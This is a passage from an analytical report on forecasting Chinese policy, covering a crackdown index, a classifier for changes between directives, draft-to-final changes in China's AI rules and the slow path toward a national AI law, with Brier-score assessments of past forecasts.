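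On 30 June 2020 the NPCSC imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, with penalties of up to life in prison for crimes such as subversion and secession, but Beijing did not send troops against the protesters. Whether the index was right depends on how one defines the event. In the title of an essay published that October, the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui (2020, *Crackdown*) called what Hong Kong faced "Tiananmen 2.0", which would make the law a hit for the index. In their slides for a 2021 conference, *Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns*, Chan and Zhong asked whether China would "crack down on Hong Kong protesters", and the law fits that wording too.

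But their January 2020 paper was about a military crackdown like Tiananmen, and they wrote it before anyone outside the leadership knew about the law. It is fairer to score the index on that narrower question. No such crackdown happened, so the peaks of August and November 2019 were false alarms. Even on the broad definition, which counts the law as a crackdown, the timing was poor, since the law came almost 11 months after the first peak and more than seven months after the second. If a reader of the index had given a 70 percent chance of a crackdown by the end of 2020, the forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.49 under the narrow definition and 0.09 under the broad one.

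### Comparing one directive with the next

Newspapers show which subjects the leadership wants to promote, while directives show what officials must do and often change without any announcement. Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, try to detect these changes by comparing documents in pairs. Given an earlier and a later directive, a person or a model first decides whether they govern the same policy and, if so, how the later one affects the earlier. Experts labelled 1,000 pairs from a large collection of Chinese government documents.

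| Label | What the later directive does | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Continues the policy unchanged | 255 | A city reissues its annual notice on work-injury insurance |
| Expansion | Adds coverage, resources or obligations, or makes the rules stricter | 171 | A ministry adds staffing standards to a village water programme |
| Restriction | Narrows coverage, relaxes obligations or makes the rules less strict | 176 | Guangdong ends higher electricity prices for named steel mills |
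| Reversal | Repeals or materially reverses the policy | 127 | A city repeals its plan to help firms list their shares |
| Irrelevant | Concerns a different policy | 271 | Two cities each regulate their own gas supply |

Asking about the policy first makes a labeller consider whether two documents with very different wording belong together. For instance, Beijing justified lifting its zero-COVID controls in 2022 in terms of economic growth and social stability, while the original orders had been about controlling an epidemic. Software that matched documents by vocabulary could easily miss the connection.

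To see how reliably people can do this, Chang and colleagues had two experts label the same 119 pairs independently. They chose the same label for 75.6 percent of them. This looks better than it is, because both experts marked about two-thirds of the pairs irrelevant and would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

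The experts would agree about 48 percent of the time by chance, which gives κ = (0.756 − 0.484)/(1 − 0.484), or about 0.527. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts agreed well on whether two directives were related (κ = 0.730) but poorly on the direction of smaller changes. In the 20 cases where both saw a continuation, an expansion or a restriction, they picked the same one only seven times.

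GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, given only instructions, reached κ between 0.256 and 0.282 against the expert labels. All four date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well do better. Chang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight Chinese model with 14 billion parameters, on the labelled pairs, and it reached 0.524 on pairs it had not seen.

The two figures measure different things, although Chang and colleagues describe this as reaching the human ceiling. The 0.527 is how well two experts agreed with each other under the final rules, while the 0.524 is how well the model agreed with earlier labels, which other annotators had assigned under a looser test of whether two directives were related. The two experts matched those earlier labels on relatedness in only about 44 percent of cases. When one coder relabelled 117 pairs under the strict rules,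 the trained model's κ against the new labels was 0.113, compared with 0.255 for untrained GPT-5. That sample is small and deliberately full of borderline cases, but the training seems to have taught the model the original labellers' habits along with the task.

### What the method finds in China's AI policy

Chang and colleagues applied their classifier to 66,053 pairs of AI-related directives from 1980 to 2024. The pairs came from a collection of nearly five million documents, from national ministries down to counties, but the AI study went no lower than the provincial level. The classifier marked more than nine in ten pairs as irrelevant. The rest break down as follows, with each era named after its leader.

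| Era | Pairs | Consistency | Expansion | Restriction | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang Zemin, 1993–2002 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hu Jintao, 2003–2012 | 716 | 128 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
| Xi Jinping, 2013–2024 | 65,311 | 3,109 | 1,147 | 86 | 18 |

Expansions of Beijing's AI policy under Xi outnumber restrictions by 13 to one, but these counts don't show whether the policy has loosened or tightened. In the codebook, "expansion" covers stricter rules and new obligations as well as new funding. A directive that made more companies register their algorithms would count as an expansion, while one that exempted some of them would count as a restriction. Chang and colleagues write that the record contradicts the steady tightening "often portrayed in Western media", but steady tightening would also produce many expansions and few restrictions. To test their claim, the expansions would have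 to be split into those that add support and those that add duties.

The 18 reversals are weak evidence of a change under Xi, because about 99 percent of all the pairs come from his era. If reversals had been just as common among related pairs before 2013, the earlier eras combined would have produced fewer than one, so finding none is unsurprising.

Only about 264 of the 1,147 expansions involve a later document from the central government, and the rest largely record how provinces carried out policy. Changes of direction made up 9.7 percent of pairs for national documents and 7.6 percent for ministries, compared with 1.6 percent for provinces. Someone forecasting Beijing's decisions should therefore start with the central documents, even though they supply only about one pair in 18.

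The classifier makes mistakes on individual pairs. Chang and colleagues hand-checked ten of its high-confidence findings of change in a separate batch of recent documents, and eight were correct. The collection also leaves out classified directives and unpublished Party documents, so it cannot show changes that Beijing made only in them.

The method can only detect changes, because it needs the later directive before it can compare anything. That is useful when an agency buries a repeal in a routine list, because an outsider may otherwise notice months late, but it doesn't predict what the next directive will do. The Policy Change Index is closer to forecasting, but it also starts by detecting a change, in the newspaper, and depends on the further claim that policy will follow.

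Detection can still help a forecaster by supplying base rates, such as how often a ministry tightens a new rule within two years of issuing it. A researcher could calculate these rates from dated pairs, but Chang and colleagues have not published them. The 1,000 labelled pairs would be unsuitable for this because the sample was designed to contain far more reversals and restrictions than a random one would.

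### Predicting when rules will appear

A forecaster may also want to know how many rules an agency will issue next month, whatever they contain. Hsu and Fan (2021) tried to predict this for China's banking regulator in *Predicting Chinese Banking Policy Incidence Using a VAR Model*, a working paper from the University of Massachusetts. They counted the regulator's rules for each month from February 2005 to December 2017 and looked for other data series that changed before the monthly counts did.

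Their tool, a vector autoregression, predicts several series at once from the recent past of all of them. With Y(t) standing for the month's values, it takes the form

Y(t) = a + A₁Y(t−1) + … + A₅Y(t−5) + error,

where a and the A terms are numbers that the model estimates from the data. Hsu and Fan used three series: the regulator's own count, the number of rules from the foreign exchange agency, and a count of construction-related State Council regulations. Construction rules tended to come before more banking rules, perhaps because banks finance much of China's building. Foreign exchange rules tended to come before fewer. Interest rates, inflation and property investment did not help, and neither did mentions of economic reform or financial risk in the People's Daily.

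The last result is some evidence against the theory behind the Policy Change Index, but it concerns only routine rules and two simple word counts. A newspaper might well announce a new national programme without indicating how many notices a regulator will issue in May.

Hsu and Fan report that the model explains 55 percent of the variation in the banking count, but this figure overstates the model's success. They modelled the change from one month to the next, which is partly predictable even when the counts are random, because a quieter month usually follows an unusually busy one. If the counts varied randomly around a fixed average, a model with five months of history would still explain about 42 percent of the variation in the changes, and it would give those months weights of −0.83, −0.67, −0.50, −0.33 and −0.17. Hsu and Fan's weights are similar, at −0.76, −0.72, −0.51, −0.29 and −0.09.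 Most of the model's apparent success could therefore come from the counts returning to their average, with the two other agencies adding a little.

Hsu and Fan trained the model on the months up to June 2017 and forecast the remaining six. The true counts all fell inside the model's 95 percent ranges, but those ranges would span roughly 12 rules, because the model's typical error in the training data was about three rules a month. Hsu and Fan did not compare the model with a simple forecast such as the regulator's average month, so the test cannot show whether the other two series improved the forecasts. The approach would be harder to apply to AI, because Chinese agencies issue only a few binding AI measures a year and most monthly counts would be zero.

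## Draft rules and how they change before adoption

Chinese agencies usually publish an AI rule as a draft for comment well before adopting it. The draft sets out the subject, the proposed duties and the agency in charge. Outsiders still have to judge whether the agency will adopt the rule, when, and with which clauses.

### From public controversy to draft

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the clauses of two finished rules back through press articles, expert reports and conversations with people who had advised the drafters. One rule covers recommendation algorithms, which determine what users see in a news or video feed. The other covers "deep synthesis", the official Chinese term for media that AI has generated or altered.

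Both rules began with a public controversy. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The People's Daily rebutted him that month without naming the app. In September 2017 the newspaper's website published three articles in three days criticizing recommendation algorithms, with a call for better regulation in the last. Concern about deepfakes grew quickly in February 2019, when an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a television clip. Outsiders could learn the subject of a future rule from these episodes, but very little about its timing. The CAC published its draft on recommendation algorithms almost four years after the three articles.

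Experts and companies worked on the content of the rules. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee, which chose to work on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and software for detecting illegal content. By the end of 2022, China had rules on the first two. The alliance had put a slide deck describing the committee's work online in 2020, so a reader could have anticipated both subjects more than a year before the draft rules appeared.

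People outside the government also changed what went into the rules. A September 2020 magazine exposé described how delivery apps pushed riders to run red lights. The CAC's August 2021 draft included protections for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms, and advisers told Sheehan that the article was the reason. In May 2020, Tencent's research institute argued that "deepfake" was a loaded word and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted the term but gave it a much wider definition that covered AI-generated text and image enhancement, which may not have been what Tencent wanted.

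The best clue to timing was a five-year outline on law that the Party's Central Committee issued in December 2020. It listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the internet problems to address. The draft rules on algorithms followed nearly nine months later, and those on deepfakes nearly 14 months later.

Most of the drafting happens out of public view. According to Sheehan, one of the CAC's bureaus writes the text, sometimes after consulting more than 100 experts, and sends it to the CAC's other bureaus and then to other ministries. After that review, the CAC publishes the draft for public comment, and the ministries later see a revised version. Because other agencies have already had a chance to object to a published draft, it is much stronger evidence of future policy than a scholar's proposal.

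The second round with the ministries can add duties. The final rule on recommendation algorithms included a ban, missing from the draft, on using them for monopolistic practices. Sheehan attributes the ban to the market regulator, which had joined as a co-signatory.

Outsiders can often tell which bureau wrote a draft from the address given for public comments. Sheehan used this to link the recommendation and deep synthesis rules to the CAC's legal bureau and the generative AI draft to its cybersecurity coordination bureau. Comments on the December 2025 draft on AI companions went to the CAC's network management technology bureau. Each bureau tends to have its own circle of advisers, so the address can help outsiders choose whose articles to read while the text is under revision.

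Sheehan's account starts from known outcomes, as does the claim that analysts could have predicted Yugoslavia's break with Moscow. Sheehan leaves out scandals that led to no rule, so the account can't show how often a scandal or an expert committee leads to one.

### Six rules and their intervals

The table lists the main AI rules that went through a public draft. The final date comes from the adopted text where possible, though agencies sometimes publish the text days later.

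| Rule | Draft | Final | Days between | Change from draft to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 Aug 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 | 126 | Tighter: ban on monopolistic uses added |
| Deep synthesis | 28 Jan 2022 | 25 Nov 2022 | 301 | No clear direction; the scope had widened before the draft |
| Generative AI | 11 Apr 2023 | 10 Jul 2023 | 90 | Looser |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 14 Sep 2024 | 7 Mar 2025 | 174 | No clear direction |
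| AI ethics review | 22 Aug 2025 | 2 Apr 2026 | 223 | Slightly tighter |
| AI companions | 27 Dec 2025 | 10 Apr 2026 | 104 | Looser for companies, tighter on children |

The ethics rule requires universities, research institutes and companies to have committees that review risky AI projects. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the agencies kept most of the draft but removed the words "where conditions permit", which had limited the committee requirement. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) dates the final text to 20 March, which would shorten the interval between draft and final text to 210 days.

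Agencies adopted all six drafts. The median interval is 150 days, or about five months, which is the midpoint of the two middle intervals, 126 and 174 days. The median is the same with either date for the ethics rule.

These figures deserve little confidence. If agencies adopted only 61 percent of drafts, six drafts in a row would still be adopted about 5 percent of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as in the estimate of the chance of war in Korea, gives 7/8, or 88 percent. This is probably still too high, because people remember and list the rules that passed. The CAC never adopted the draft data security measures it published in May 2019, though a national law and a State Council regulation later covered many of the same issues.

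The median also depends on what counts as an AI rule. The CAC published its draft on facial recognition in August 2023 and the final text 583 days later, in March 2025. Including it would raise the median to 174 days and nearly double the longest interval. A newer draft covers digital virtual humans, meaning computer-generated characters that act like people. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* (2026) reports that the consultation opened in April 2026 and closed on 6 May. In early December 2026 that draft was at most 248 days old. The deep synthesis rule took 301 days to go from draft to final text, so the lack of a final text by then would not be a sign that the draft had failed.

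The intervals are still useful for short-range questions. Suppose someone had asked, on the day the companion draft came out, whether agencies would adopt it within six months. Of the five earlier drafts that had become final by then, including the one on facial recognition, three had done so within six months. Adding one imaginary case to each outcome gives 4/7, or 57 percent. The agencies adopted the draft in 104 days, so the forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.18, somewhat better than a coin flip.

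A forecasting question about a rule's adoption has to specify which date counts. The companion rule is dated 10 April 2026 but took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. A question asking whether the rule would be "in place" by the end of June would have no agreed answer.

### Generative AI in 2023

The April 2023 draft, published less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, set requirements that no company could meet. Providers had to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and their models' output had to be "true and accurate". Chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text from the web, much of it false, and they sometimes invent facts. If a model produced banned content, the company had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence.

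ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* shows that the April draft required companies to ensure that training data was true and accurate, while the final version only required them to "employ effective measures" to improve it. The duty on outputs changed in the same way, and the three-month deadline was dropped. The final text, available in English as Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), also exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The April draft had covered development as well as use.

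Two requirements remained. Companies could not infringe intellectual property in their training, and their models had to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of 12 virtues that includes patriotism and harmony.

Commentators identified the weak clauses before July but mostly did not say what would happen to them. In his 2023 paper, Sheehan called the accuracy requirement "a potentially insurmountable hurdle for AI chatbots to clear" and described an open argument over how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry, but he didn't predict which side would win. The paper came out on 10 July, the same date as the final text, and Carnegie added a note that the new version was "significantly less restrictive". Readers could have taken "insurmountable" to mean that the clause would have to change, which was right, or that Beijing was about to make chatbots illegal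 in practice.

### Forecasts of the companion rule

The draft of December 2025 covered "anthropomorphic" services, which imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. This time several people made predictions while officials were still revising the text, so these can be compared with the outcome. The table is based on the English texts in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction* and *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026).

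| Subject | Draft, 27 December 2025 | Final, 10 April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Art. 2: any human-like service with emotional interaction | Art. 2: only "continuous" emotional interaction; customer service, work assistants, education and others exempt | Looser |
| Values in training data | Art. 10(1): data must fit core socialist values and reflect traditional Chinese culture | Art. 11(1): data must be lawful and fit core socialist values | Culture clause gone, values clause kept |
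| Training on users' data | Art. 15: separate consent for interaction data or sensitive personal information | Art. 16: separate consent only for interaction data that is sensitive personal information | Looser |
| Suicide and self-harm | Art. 11: a human operator must take over the conversation | Art. 13: the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Looser |
| Older users | Art. 13: no imitation of their relatives | Art. 15: guidance and risk warnings | Looser |
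| Minors | Art. 12: guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Art. 14: no virtual relatives or partners; guardian's consent for other services under age 14 | Mostly tighter |
| Penalties | Art. 29: warnings, orders to correct, suspension | Art. 30: fines of up to 200,000 yuan as well | Tighter |

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes ChinAI, predicted that the clause on core socialist values in training data would get "watered down" because officials would find it very hard to enforce. The final text still requires companies to use data that fits those values, but it dropped a requirement from the same clause that the data reflect traditional Chinese culture. Ding was wrong if he meant that the duty about socialist values would weaken, which is the natural reading, but right if losing any part of the clause counts as watering it down. He gave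 no probability, but if his phrase "I would predict" means 75 percent, his Brier score is 0.56 on the first reading and 0.06 on the second.

Citing the wrong article can also change the answer to a forecasting question. Ding cited Article 6, but the clause on training data was in Article 10. Article 6 of the draft encouraged companies to build an "application ecosystem" consistent with core socialist values, and the final Article 6 has no such phrase. A question written with his citation unchecked would have resolved in his favour because of a sentence that had nothing to do with training data.

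The same issue of ChinAI translated a commentary by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large Chinese securities firm. Chen expected companies to object together, and expected the final version to differ significantly from the draft, as in 2023. The second forecast was correct, since the table shows major changes to nearly every subject. But it was an easy forecast, because agencies nearly always change something and "significant" is vague.

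The forecasts about separate consent were more useful. A Chinese standard allows companies to train on users' conversations by default if users can reach the opt-out in four clicks or fewer. The draft would have required each user to agree specifically, and Geopolitechs expected this to make such data almost impossible to obtain. In February, about six weeks before the final text, Singer and Sheehan (2026) called the clause "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely" in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*.

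China's draft rules on AI companions required separate consent for all data from users' interactions and for all sensitive personal information. The final version requires it only for sensitive personal information within the interaction data. China's privacy law already requires separate consent for processing sensitive personal information, so the new clause adds little. Companies still have to identify the sensitive parts of users' interactions, such as what people tell an AI companion about their health and other private matters.

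Singer and Sheehan also doubted that the CAC would apply such strict rules to every chatbot, since that would hurt China's competitiveness in AI. The narrower Article 2 supports their view. But they did not foresee the ban on virtual partners for minors, and neither did Ding or Chen. All four mainly considered what companies would resist, which is a poor way to predict changes that make a rule stricter. Chinese regulators' earlier severe restrictions on video games for minors might have been a better guide.

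The generative AI and companion rules suggest how to predict changes to individual clauses. Officials tended to soften duties that were expensive or technically impossible, such as guaranteeing true outputs, putting a human into a conversation, or getting consent before training on ordinary chats. They kept the political language. A clause about core socialist values is vague enough for companies to accept, and few officials would want to argue for removing it. Ding drew on the softened accuracy clause of 2023, but that year's values clause was the closer precedent, and it had survived. This pattern comes from two rules whose outcomes were already known, so the next few drafts will test it better.

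### A safety framework as early warning

Technical standards bodies sometimes take up a subject before regulators do. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of risks and possible responses. As Singer and Sheehan point out, it listed "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products". The CAC published draft rules on the same problem about three months later.

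The phrase is much more specific than a general concern about AI and mental health, so a coincidence is less likely. There were other reasons to expect a rule. Chinese policy discussions often cited the American lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and the 2023 generative AI rules already had a vague provision on addiction. A forecaster who noticed the new entry in September should have raised the probability of a companion rule, but not to near certainty, because the framework names many risks and most of them had no dedicated rule by the end of the year. A better estimate would require the share of newly listed risks that get a draft within a year, which can't be calculated from one success.

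Geopolitechs quotes Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, on the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which called for faster development of companion AI. Someone who read only that plan might have predicted subsidies. The final rule restricts these services but also encourages their use for elderly companionship and child-appropriate care.

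Standards can also show how a rule will work in practice. While the CAC was revising the companion draft, TC260 asked for proposals for an accompanying standard, and the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, a committee member, suggested a test for emotional interaction. A system would meet the test if it satisfied two of three conditions: it actively recognised the user's emotions, the results affected its answers, and it responded in a consistently empathetic style. The eventual rule instead relied on the word "continuous" and a list of exemptions. A proposal by one member, even an influential one, is weaker evidence than a published standard.

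TC260 has since published documents that allow a proper test. In spring 2026 it released a 90-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the report proposed eight new standards and prioritized six of them for the next one to two years. Framework 3.0 followed, and the newsletter covered it in September 2026. Forecasters could now list the newly named risks, estimate the probability that each will be covered by a draft rule by September 2027, and later score the forecasts.

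### Soft text and strict enforcement

Comparing a draft with the final rule may not tell a forecaster much, because the CAC can enforce a mild text harshly. The rule of July 2023 left the registration process for algorithms formally unchanged, so companies still only had to file information with the CAC. But Sheehan found that officials began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made registration work more like a licence. In October 2023 a standards body published draft tests for models to pass before registering. At least 90 percent of answers to politically sensitive prompts had to be acceptable, and objectionable material had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset. Someone who had read only the softened text would have underestimated how hard it was to launch a chatbot.

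But the standard also softened. According to ChinAI, the first version required companies to keep a blacklist of data sources, and later drafts dropped this requirement. Singer and Sheehan think Chinese AI companies probably still face the heaviest compliance burden in the world, but that officials have been simplifying the process over the past three years.

The companion rule is harder to judge because it took effect only in July 2026. Caixin Global reported that Alibaba and ByteDance disabled persona features in their chatbots in response. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins puts at about $30,000, would matter little to either company, but the same article lets regulators order a company to stop the service, which is a much more serious threat.

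Softer wording still makes a difference. Under the April 2023 draft, every chatbot that made a factual mistake would have broken the rules, so the CAC could have punished any company it chose. Under the July text, a company can try to comply and point to the measures it has taken. The wording and the burden on companies need separate forecasts. Forecasters can check the published text to see whether a clause survived, but to judge the burden they need evidence such as how long registrations take or how many services regulators suspend.

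## Legislative plans and the long wait for an AI law

The CAC and its partner agencies took a median of five months to turn a draft AI rule into a final one. A national law takes far longer, and it usually first appears in public in the work plans of the cabinet and the legislature. According to NPC Observer's archive, the NPCSC has adopted five-year plans since 1993 and annual plans since 2008. The State Council issues its own annual plan, which no longer listed the AI law in 2025.

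### "Submit", "prepare" and "research"

The State Council's plan for 2026 lists 14 bills to submit to the NPCSC, each with a drafting agency, and another 28 that ministries would only prepare for submission, with no drafting agencies named (translation by China IP Law Update). The bills in the first group move quickly. By 25 August, lawmakers were already reviewing at least four of them, on water, road safety, lawyers and defence mobilisation (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026).

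A promise to research legislation is weaker still, since it need not name a bill. In March 2026 Zhao Leji, the NPCSC's chairman, said the legislature would write four new laws that year, on finance, financial stability, public-interest lawsuits and transnational corruption. He promised only more research on AI, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the NPCSC had adopted two of the four laws by 6 November.

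A call for more research can also be a polite refusal. Delegates to the National People's Congress propose hundreds of bills a year, and ministries respond through the legislature's committees. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, by Changhao Wei, reports that regulators agreed "in principle" with a proposed law on drones and other low-flying aircraft but thought a comprehensive statute premature. The committee advised them to strengthen research and propose legislation "at the appropriate time". The agriculture ministry, by contrast, called a law on farm insurance "very necessary", and the committee promised to push for a place in the 2026 plan. Delegates also proposed an AI law, but the committees' reports contained no meaningful news about it.

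The NPCSC's five-year plan of September 2023 has 79 top-priority projects in Category I, 51 in Category II and about a dozen possible topics in Category III. Zhao called the plan "aspirational and guiding in nature". AI moved up from Category III of the previous plan to a paragraph at the end of Category I that lists broad areas for legislation without naming bills. NPC Observer (2023) cautioned that the paragraph gave AI legislation priority but did not guarantee that lawmakers would consider an AI law.

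Bills dropped from the plans can also return. The 2023 plan omitted seven unfinished projects from the 2018 plan, including a law on Antarctic activities. NPC Observer doubted that officials had abandoned that law, because a committee had already finished a draft, and the NPCSC adopted it in November 2026. Other bills stall despite support from the Party's leadership. The Central Committee expressly called for a Cultural Industry Promotion Law in 2014, and officials published two drafts in 2019, but it still had not passed by 2023, when the NPCSC moved it down to Category II.

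### How often planned laws pass

Rory Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, measured these delays in *Authoritarian Gridlock?* (online 2018, print 2020). According to the abstract published by NPC Observer (2018), 48 percent of laws did not pass within the period set in the legislative plans, and about 12 percent took more than ten years. The five-year plans began in 1993, so the figures cover at most 25 years.

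NPC Observer's counts cover the 13th National People's Congress (2018 to 2023). The table shows them alongside Truex's figure and ADVANT Nctm's one-year count.

| Kind of entry | Period | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I project, five-year plan | 2018–2023 | 52 of 69 reviewed | 75% |
| Category II project, five-year plan | 2018–2023 | 14 of 47 reviewed | 30% |
| Bill scheduled for submission, annual plan | 2025 | 12 of 16 passed or otherwise completed | 75% |
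| Law in a plan (Truex) | Up to 2018 | Passed within the planned period | 52% |

The two 75 percent figures measure different things. NPC Observer counts a project as complete once lawmakers have reviewed it, even if they never passed it, so the share that became law within the term was probably lower. The AI law doesn't fit any row well, because it has never been a named project in a five-year plan or a bill scheduled for submission. The closest precedent is a similar paragraph in the 2018 plan, which listed defence and national security, and the legislature later passed a fair number of bills on both. Several narrow AI bills would fulfil the 2023 paragraph as well as one big law would, and lawmakers have already started by adding AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law.

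Truex links delays in passing laws to division within the ruling coalition, and faster passage to sudden public attention. His main case is the Food Safety Law, which the NPCSC passed in February 2009, months after tainted baby milk had sickened about 300,000 children. AI policy leaves plenty of room for division, since several agencies share responsibility for it and the State Council has not named one to draft the AI legislation it promises. A serious AI accident could speed up a law, but its timing would be hard to forecast.

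Once a bill reaches the legislature, its progress is easier to predict. NPC Observer's *Term Review* (2023) covers the 110 bills that the 13th Congress passed. Lawmakers normally review a new law three times, at sessions about two months or more apart. The 51 bills with three reviews took 9.8 months on average, and most took between six and 14. The longer wait usually comes before the second review, because lawmakers want to settle the main disputes by then. These figures leave out the 15 bills still pending when the term ended, so they somewhat understate how long the process takes.

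One question is whether China will adopt a single national AI law by 31 December 2027. If lawmakers first review the law by the end of June 2027, they would have at least six months to adopt it, and six months is at the fast end of the usual time between first review and adoption. They could still meet the deadline with a later start, since they adopted the law against cross-border corruption 73 days after first reviewing it on 25 August 2026.

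The legislature can also keep a bill hidden. It passed the Hong Kong national security law within 12 days of the first review. NPC Observer's *The Chinese Legislature's Hidden Agenda* (2022) describes a more mundane cause of secrecy, a length limit. Official reports on meetings of the Council of Chairpersons, the group of leaders that convenes the NPCSC's sessions, cannot exceed 1,000 characters, which probably led officials to omit five bills from one report in November 2021. One was the Company Law revision, which Zhang Linghan later cited as a bill that had dropped off the plans and still passed. An AI law would affect thousands of companies, so officials would probably publish a draft for comment, as they did with most of the AI rules.

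### The AI law since 2023

| Date | Signal | Commitment to a single AI law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council puts a draft AI law on its "prepare" list | Named bill, no date |
| September 2023 | NPCSC lists AI as an area in Category I | None |
| May 2024 | State Council repeats the 2023 entry | Named bill, no date |
| July 2024 | Party's Central Committee calls for a system to regulate AI safety | None |
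| May 2025 | State Council replaces the entry with "legislation for the sound development" of AI | None |
| October 2025 | Central Committee calls for better AI laws in its advice on the next five-year plan | None |
| March 2026 | Zhao Leji and the justice minister promise more research | None |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council promises faster "comprehensive legislation" on AI | Likely, but no title or drafting agency |
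| 31 July 2026 | A planning agency spokesman promises to speed up the "AI Law" | Named law, no date |
| 3 November 2026 | A planning agency official promises faster "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation | Likely, but no title or date |

The State Council's language clearly became warmer in 2026, but the NPCSC's did not. In its 2026 plan, quoted in Legal Daily (2026), a newspaper that covers the justice system, the NPCSC tells the departments concerned to press on with research and drafting on AI, with review as circumstances allow. It used essentially the same sentence in 2025. Because the NPCSC sets the legislature's agenda, its unchanged wording is a good reason for caution about the State Council's new promises.

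Both later promises came from the NDRC, the planning agency. Securities Times (2026) reported that its spokesman, Jiang Yi, used the title "AI Law" at a press conference. Neither the State Council nor the NPCSC has used that title in an annual plan since 2024. In the same month as the press conference, the Politburo called for a better system of AI governance, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). In November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC deputy department head, said the new legislation would build the "four beams and eight pillars" of China's AI law, a common phrase for a main structure. Caixin reports that Wang also promised faster laws on data, computing power and algorithms. This sounds like a short framework statute with more detailed rules under it. Wang did not say when a draft would reach lawmakers.

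Three days later the NPCSC ended its session. It ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body promoted by Beijing, but there was still no AI law. In *2026*, a post on a translation blog on 8 December, Cowhig (2026) said that lawmakers would discuss a draft in 2027 and pass it that year or in 2028. The post gives no source for these dates, but it reproduces a question Cowhig put to ChatGPT, which already assumed that the legislature would pass an AI law the following year. An answer to such a question is poor evidence for the timetable.

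### What the 2025 readings predicted

Zhang Linghan saw no loss of urgency in the new wording of May 2025, writing that a unified law remained a top priority and would advance together with narrower ones. This implies that officials would return to the unified law in later plans. Someone who saw a retreat would have expected the vague wording to stay and officials to regulate AI through amendments and departmental rules. Geopolitechs took a middle position that June, agreeing that Beijing wasn't giving up on regulation but saying it would be "genuinely surprised" by a law resembling the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for each class.

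The May 2026 plan supports Zhang's view, because the word "comprehensive" is hard to reconcile with a decision to drop the law. But officials had still not listed a bill, and 18 months after the entry vanished there was no official draft. If "no loss of urgency" meant that the law would arrive about as soon as the 2023 entry had suggested, Zhang was wrong. Geopolitechs has been right so far, though it set no deadline.

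Zhang's emphasis also shifted. On 2 May, Zhang (2026) wrote in *Progressive AI regulation* that China's approach stood out "not for a single overarching law" but for quick responses to particular problems. Nine days later, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation. The statements are compatible, since Zhang was describing past practice and the State Council was announcing a plan. But a reader who relied on Zhang to predict the next plan would have expected less from that plan.

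Other Chinese scholars favoured going slowly. Yao Xu of Fudan University recommended "moving fast in small steps" in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that China should make rules for particular sectors first and write a unified law when conditions were ripe. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years were data, algorithm registration and liability. Zhi gave no date for a unified law, but would be unlikely to list those priorities if one were due within months.

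### Scoring the forecasts

Few forecasts of the AI law include a date. Apart from the Global Times story of 2023 and the Geopolitechs forecast of 2024, the main example is Cowhig's. It will resolve by the end of 2028, and because it expresses no doubt, it will score either 0 or 1. A June 2026 essay in Twenty-First Century, a Hong Kong journal, forecast that China would move ahead with drafting, which could stay true for a decade without a law.

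Reading too much into the legislative plans can make forecasts less accurate. Suppose forecasters had been asked at the start of 2023, 2024 and 2025 whether lawmakers would hold a first review of an AI bill that year. The answer was no each time. A forecaster who gave 75 percent each year, the rate for Category I projects over a whole five-year term, would have had a Brier score of 0.56, while one who gave 10 percent would have scored 0.01.

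Forecasts about other laws have been more accurate. In 2023 NPC Observer named five bills as the top candidates for review by the full congress, which meets once a year, at its four remaining sessions. Three have passed: the revised law on the State Council's organisation in 2024, an amended law on congress delegates in 2025 (Changhao Wei, *Year in Review*, 2025), and the National Development Planning Law in 2026. The other two, on criminal procedure and the central bank, could still come up in March 2027. NPC Observer also expected one bill per session, but the congress passed three laws in March 2026, according to China Daily's *National legislature concludes annual session* (2026).

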